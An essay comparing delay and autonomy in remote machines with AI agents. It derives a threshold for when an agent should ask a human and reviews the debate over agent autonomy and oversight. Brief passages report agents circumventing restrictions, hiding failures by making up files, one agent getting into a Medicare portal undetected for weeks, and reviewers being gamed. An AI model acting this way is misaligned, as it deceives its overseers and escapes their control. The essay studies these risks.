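The surgeons in Operation Lindbergh worked with a delay of 155 milliseconds. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice that one of its agents had got into a Medicare portal, about thirty million times as long. Across the cases between these extremes, designers left very different decisions to the machine:

| Case | Delay before a correction | Pace of the surroundings | Decisions left to the machine | Result of an error |
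|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote surgery | about 0.02 to 0.2 s | Tissue can move or bleed within a second | Almost none | Injury to the patient |
| ETS-VII arm, force-feedback trials | 6 to 7 s | Still | Almost none | Too much force on the satellite |
| ROTEX arm | 6 to 7 s | Mostly still, with one drifting object | Fine corrections from its own sensors | A missed grasp or a damaged part |
| Lunokhod | about 5 to 25 s | Still | Emergency stops | A lost rover |
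| Remote Agent on Deep Space 1 | over 13 min | Almost nothing changes | The plan, the commands and simple repairs | Lost test time |
| Perseverance, driving | usually a day or more | Mostly still | Its path around hazards, its schedule, some targets | Usually a lost day, at worst a stuck rover |
| Perseverance, landing | about 22 min | Changes within seconds | Everything | A crash |
| DART | No correction possible | A satellite getting closer at 1.5 m/s | Everything | A collision |
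| AI agents | Seconds to months | From private files to live systems | Whatever their permissions allow | From a discarded draft to a break-in |

### Does a longer delay mean more autonomy?

The rule that a machine should do more for itself as the delay grows fits surgery and the Mars landing, but few of the cases in between. Lunokhod's drivers kept direct control even though their delay was longer than the one at which SRI's nut program cut the job's time to less than a fifth. ROTEX and ETS-VII had about the same delay but dealt with it in opposite ways. DART was in low Earth orbit, where signals take only milliseconds, yet it made every decision alone.

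Remote surgery kept direct control because engineers shortened the delay instead of giving the robot more to decide. The website Robotics Through Science Fiction objects to treating teleoperation as a poor substitute for autonomy, since in telemedicine and disaster response the purpose is to let a person see and act at a distance. Murphy (2019), in *Introduction to AI Robotics*, treats teleoperation as both a legitimate approach and a step towards more autonomous machines.

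Rover teams handed over only some decisions. Perseverance steers itself around rocks, while people still make the choices that can wait a day, such as where the rover goes.

A better rule is that the machine should make a decision if a person's answer would arrive out of date. The kT limit on direct control has the same form, because kT is the delay multiplied by how strongly the operator reacts. The rule doesn't guarantee that the machine will decide well. In the successful designs, the machine mostly took over decisions for which it had a suitable sensor, a clear test for success and a safe way to stop.

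### The argument for AI agents, premise by premise

One can build an argument for more autonomous AI agents out of this history:

1. When people answer late, asking them is expensive.
2. Designers of remote machines responded by letting the machine decide more.
3. People often answer AI agents late.
4. So AI agents should decide more for themselves.

Asking wastes time mainly when the agent sits idle until the answer comes, and often it can do other work while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only now and then and answers one question at a time. Each agent can search for the missing information, ask for it, or get on with work that doesn't depend on it. An agent with plenty of other work can do better by asking early, because the answer may arrive before the agent needs it. In 864 synthetic cases,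 a policy that took account of how the agents held one another up had an average cost 18 to 31 per cent lower than three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the person's answers are always right. It also doesn't let an agent guess and carry on, so it can't help decide whether an agent should act without asking.

Designers let remote machines decide more, but they usually tested those decisions first and limited the damage a bad one could do. People often answer AI agents late, but the delay is partly a choice, which an employer can change by paying someone to be available.

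Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also requires that the agent's mistakes would do less harm than the waiting. Delay makes asking more burdensome without making mistakes any less harmful.

Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that researchers on "adjustable autonomy" have long studied when a machine should act, ask, wait or hand over control, including what to do when the person is slow to respond.

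### When to ask: an illustration

Suppose an agent is about to take a step that could be a mistake, and it can either go ahead or wait for a person to review it. In a simple model, asking is worthwhile if

p > cT / (qL)

- p is the probability that the step is a mistake.
- c is the cost of waiting, per hour.
- T is the delay, in hours.
- q is the chance that the review catches the mistake.
- L is the loss if nobody catches it.

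Waiting costs cT, and the review saves p × q × L on average, so the rule just says to ask when the saving is greater than the cost. The numbers here are invented for illustration. With c at $50, q at 0.8 and L at $1 million, an eight-hour wait costs $400, and the agent should ask if the chance of a mistake is above 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000. If the answer takes five minutes, the wait costs about $4 and the threshold drops to about 0.0005 per cent. Smaller losses give higher thresholds:

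| Loss from a mistake | Ask after this chance of error, 8-hour delay | Same, 5-minute delay |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 50% | 0.5% |
| $10,000 | 5% | 0.05% |
| $1 million | 0.05% | 0.0005% |

If getting an answer takes overnight, an agent should proceed without asking when a mistake would cost $1,000, unless it is wrong more than half the time. When a mistake would cost $1 million, it should ask and wait until morning, even if it gets 999 out of 1,000 such steps right.

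In the model, the loss is the same however long people take to notice it. But a supervisor who is slow to answer questions is often slow to notice mistakes too, and some losses grow until somebody stops them. If a mistake costs $10,000 for every hour it continues, and the supervisor takes T hours either to answer or to notice, then both the cost of waiting and the expected loss are proportional to T, and T cancels out. The agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above about 0.6 per cent (50 ÷ 8,000), whether the delay is five minutes or a week, so in such cases a longer delay is no reason for more autonomy.

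### Estimating the chance of a mistake

The hardest number to estimate is p, the chance of a mistake on any one step. Being 95 per cent confident that p is below 0.05 per cent requires about 6,000 similar steps in a row without a mistake.

The agent's own confidence may not help it decide when to ask. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) use the same kind of threshold for a simulated robot arm that has failed at a task and must either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person. A correct repair costs 1 unit, a wrong one adds 10, and a question costs 3. The person is right 80 per cent of the time, unhelpful 15 per cent and wrong 5 per cent. With these figures, the robot should ask if its diagnoses are right less than about 59 per cent of the time.

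Pathak and Krishna tested six open AI models that interpret images and text. When the models worked from camera pictures, their stated confidence was unrelated to whether they were right, and they asked questions about as often when the penalty for asking was four times as large. Half of the model-and-task combinations tested for the effect of answer order seemed very cautious when the option that the cause could not be determined was listed last, choosing it in at least 78 per cent of cases. When it was listed first, they chose it in 6 per cent or less. Larger models might do better than these fairly small ones, but the recommendation to set the threshold from measured accuracy, not from the model's confidence, seems sensible either way.

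The formula can be misleading when the review is poor. With the eight-hour delay, if q falls from 0.8 to 0.08, the threshold for the $1 million mistake rises tenfold, to 0.5 per cent. A careless reviewer is less worth asking, but that doesn't make it safer for the agent to go ahead. The formula compares only asking with acting, and leaves out the option of denying the agent permission to take the step. That option is often best when the loss is large and nobody can review the step properly.

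*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a whole stream of actions. If a is the share that the agent takes without review, the average cost per action is

r(1 − a) + h·a(1 + βa)

Here r is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β sets how much errors spread through later unreviewed actions. If h is greater than r, people should review everything. In the published example, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is 78 per cent when h is about a third of r, and 8 per cent when h is 80 per cent of r. The model is conceptual, so the exact shares don't mean much, but it shows that spreading errors can justify a lot of review even when each review costs more than the harm it directly prevents.

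### When waiting does harm

The threshold so far counts only the time lost by waiting. If waiting also carries an expected harm W, the threshold becomes (cT + W) / (qL). For example, if leaving a problem overnight has a 1 per cent chance of causing a separate loss of $1 million, W is $10,000 and the threshold rises from 0.05 to 1.3 per cent. If the total cost of waiting, cT + W, exceeds qL, the threshold is above 100 per cent and the agent should never ask, as with a spacecraft landing on Mars.

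A time limit keeps an agent from waiting indefinitely for its user, but it caused new problems for a research group at the University of Southern California. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes software agents called Fridays that arranged the group's meetings. At first, a Friday that had left a decision to its user waited indefinitely, while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. The designers then had it decide for itself after five minutes. When one user didn't answer in time, his Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

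The later version planned several actions ahead. A Friday could ask its user, postpone the meeting to allow more time for an answer, and make the decision itself only if none came. This is often better than choosing between asking and acting, because a small, easily reversed step may remove most of the harm of waiting. The approach depends on such a step being available and on somebody having worked out how much it would burden everyone else.

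For a self-driving car, stopping is not always such a step. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog, and late answers added to the congestion. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters at two fires.

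This delay came from a queue, not from the link. For example, if each request takes 30 seconds, 20 workers can answer 40 a minute. If 60 a minute come in, after half an hour 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. The delay on an ordinary day is therefore a poor predictor of the delay when every machine meets the same problem on the same day.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, called the disruption an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault, according to Fortune (2025). Missy Cummings of George Mason University thinks the disruption shows a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote staff, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

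### How AI agents differ from remote machines

A rover can do relatively few things, and engineers can run a day's commands through a simulator before sending them. An AI agent that can write and run programs can do far more. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that nobody can list all of an agent's possible sequences of actions, because the point of an agent is to work without step-by-step instructions. Testing long sequences is also too expensive for most organizations that use agents. They conclude that people need to assess an agent's actions while it runs, which a long delay prevents.

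An agent's surroundings also change faster than a rover's. Websites, databases and other people can all change while a supervisor is reading yesterday's report. Some of those people may be hostile and try to take over the agent with their own instructions, a risk that Perseverance's surroundings on Mars don't pose.

A rover also doesn't work against its operators. Perseverance stops when it reaches its slip limit, whereas OpenAI's long-running model looked for ways around its restrictions in 2026. Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments in which agents hid failures from their users, for example by making up files. The formula above treats the chance of catching a mistake as fixed, but if an agent can predict what its reviewer won't inspect, that chance is lowest for the actions that most need review.

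It is also easier to find out why a rover did something than why an AI agent did. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes a display that shows planners why the rover chose one path over the alternatives. An AI agent can explain itself in fluent English, but Mirsky and colleagues note that such explanations can leave out things that influenced the answer.

Some differences favour the agents. Spending money can often get an AI agent a faster answer from its supervisor, but it can't make a signal reach Mars faster. In the illustration, cutting the wait from eight hours to five minutes saves $396 per question. A night-shift reviewer at $50 an hour costs $400 a shift, so the savings would cover that cost at an average of just over one question a night. Software can also be easier to repair, since people can restore a deleted file from a backup but can't travel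 to Mars to fix a rover.

Even a faster supervisor needs to know enough to help and have the power to act. Mirsky and colleagues warn that asking a person is ineffective if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to answer. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) discusses a distinction between oversight, which means observing, and control, which includes being able to act directly. DART's operators could observe but had no control. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff had an off-switch but hadn't noticed that they needed to use it.

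### Earlier comparisons

Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) also compare AI systems with remote machines. They examine supervisory control as a way to control systems built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI agents. They find conceptual and practical difficulties, because the relationship between person and machine differs from the one earlier researchers assumed.

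A sociologist who studies NASA's spacecraft teams is more optimistic. The Space Review's *NASA's Mars rovers could inspire a more ethical future for AI* presents rover teams as a model for using AI at work, because the rovers extend what people can do instead of replacing them. For example, the rover takes pictures in wavelengths people can't see, and scientists work out together what the pictures mean.

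This is a fair description of rover teams, but the claim that many of AI's ethical problems "vanish" when companies copy them goes too far. Nobody was doing a geologist's job on Mars before the rovers arrived, so they replaced no one. A company whose AI agents can do its employees' work has to decide whether to replace them, a choice NASA didn't face. The rover teams are a more useful example of how to divide decisions between people and machines, though even this use of the example depends on surroundings that don't change while people talk.

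### The dispute over agent autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compare benefits and risks for 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, across five levels of agent autonomy. The levels range from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next to one that writes and runs new code. They argue that risks to people grow as users give up more control. They find no clear benefit from full autonomy that would justify those risks, and prefer semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control. They add that very capable AI could help with problems such as hunger and climate change without being fully autonomous.

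Their best example is a 1980 warning of more than 2,000 Soviet missiles, which people found to be false by comparing separate warning systems. Waiting must have seemed dangerous then too, but a mistaken response would have caused such enormous loss that checking was clearly right.

The limit is hard to define precisely. The text defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". The table of levels includes any agent whose model creates and runs new code, which would cover an ordinary coding agent even if a person approved every command. The narrower definition is more reasonable, but somebody still has to decide which constraints count.

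Anthropic argues against requiring approval of every action, saying such a rule would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants regulators to ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. It also recommends giving users a clear view of the agent's work and simple ways to redirect it, and training models to recognize when they are unsure. In its sample, 80 per cent of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

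Monitoring and interrupting an agent works only if someone notices the problem and the harm takes longer to occur than the oversight delay. A person watching an agent rewrite a program over half an hour may well have time to step in, but even an attentive person can't stop a payment that takes a second.

Mitchell and colleagues (2026) doubt that people will stay attentive. They argue that supervising agents wears down the skills that supervision requires, much as Bainbridge warned. Their evidence is suggestive, but much of it comes from other uses of AI, such as an early study of brain activity in people writing essays. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent's user has to follow and authorize a plan as it unfolds. They suggest planting known errors to see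 whether reviewers catch them, having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, and giving them breaks and changes of task. Planted errors seem especially useful because they would measure q directly.

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, finds that shaping the task beforehand, monitoring the agent as it works, and auditing afterwards all have limits. It treats all three as necessary.

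The two sides are closer in practice than their slogans suggest. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) favours letting coding agents run through long cycles of work, but recommends that a person check irreversible steps. In the public collection of such cycles that it examines, 36 per cent include human approval, mainly for actions that are destructive, financial, or affect live or outside systems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar rule that an agent should ask if it is unlikely to succeed, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a set budget. The rule includes neither the delay nor the loss from waiting. This is a reasonable simplification for irreversible actions with large losses, since the thresholds above are tiny whether the answer takes minutes or hours.

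The remaining disagreement is mostly about the reversible actions in between, and about who has to prove what. Anthropic thinks it is too early to mandate particular forms of supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action in a long task, but calls for reducing approvals only as agents demonstrate reliability. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, similarly asks what checks would justify a given level of autonomy for a given task.

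Earned autonomy resembles how JPL let Perseverance drive itself up steeper slopes after many simulated drives. It seems the most sensible of these positions, provided the agent's track record comes from conditions like those it will face. Remote Agent deadlocked in flight after about 3,000 runs on Earth without a deadlock.
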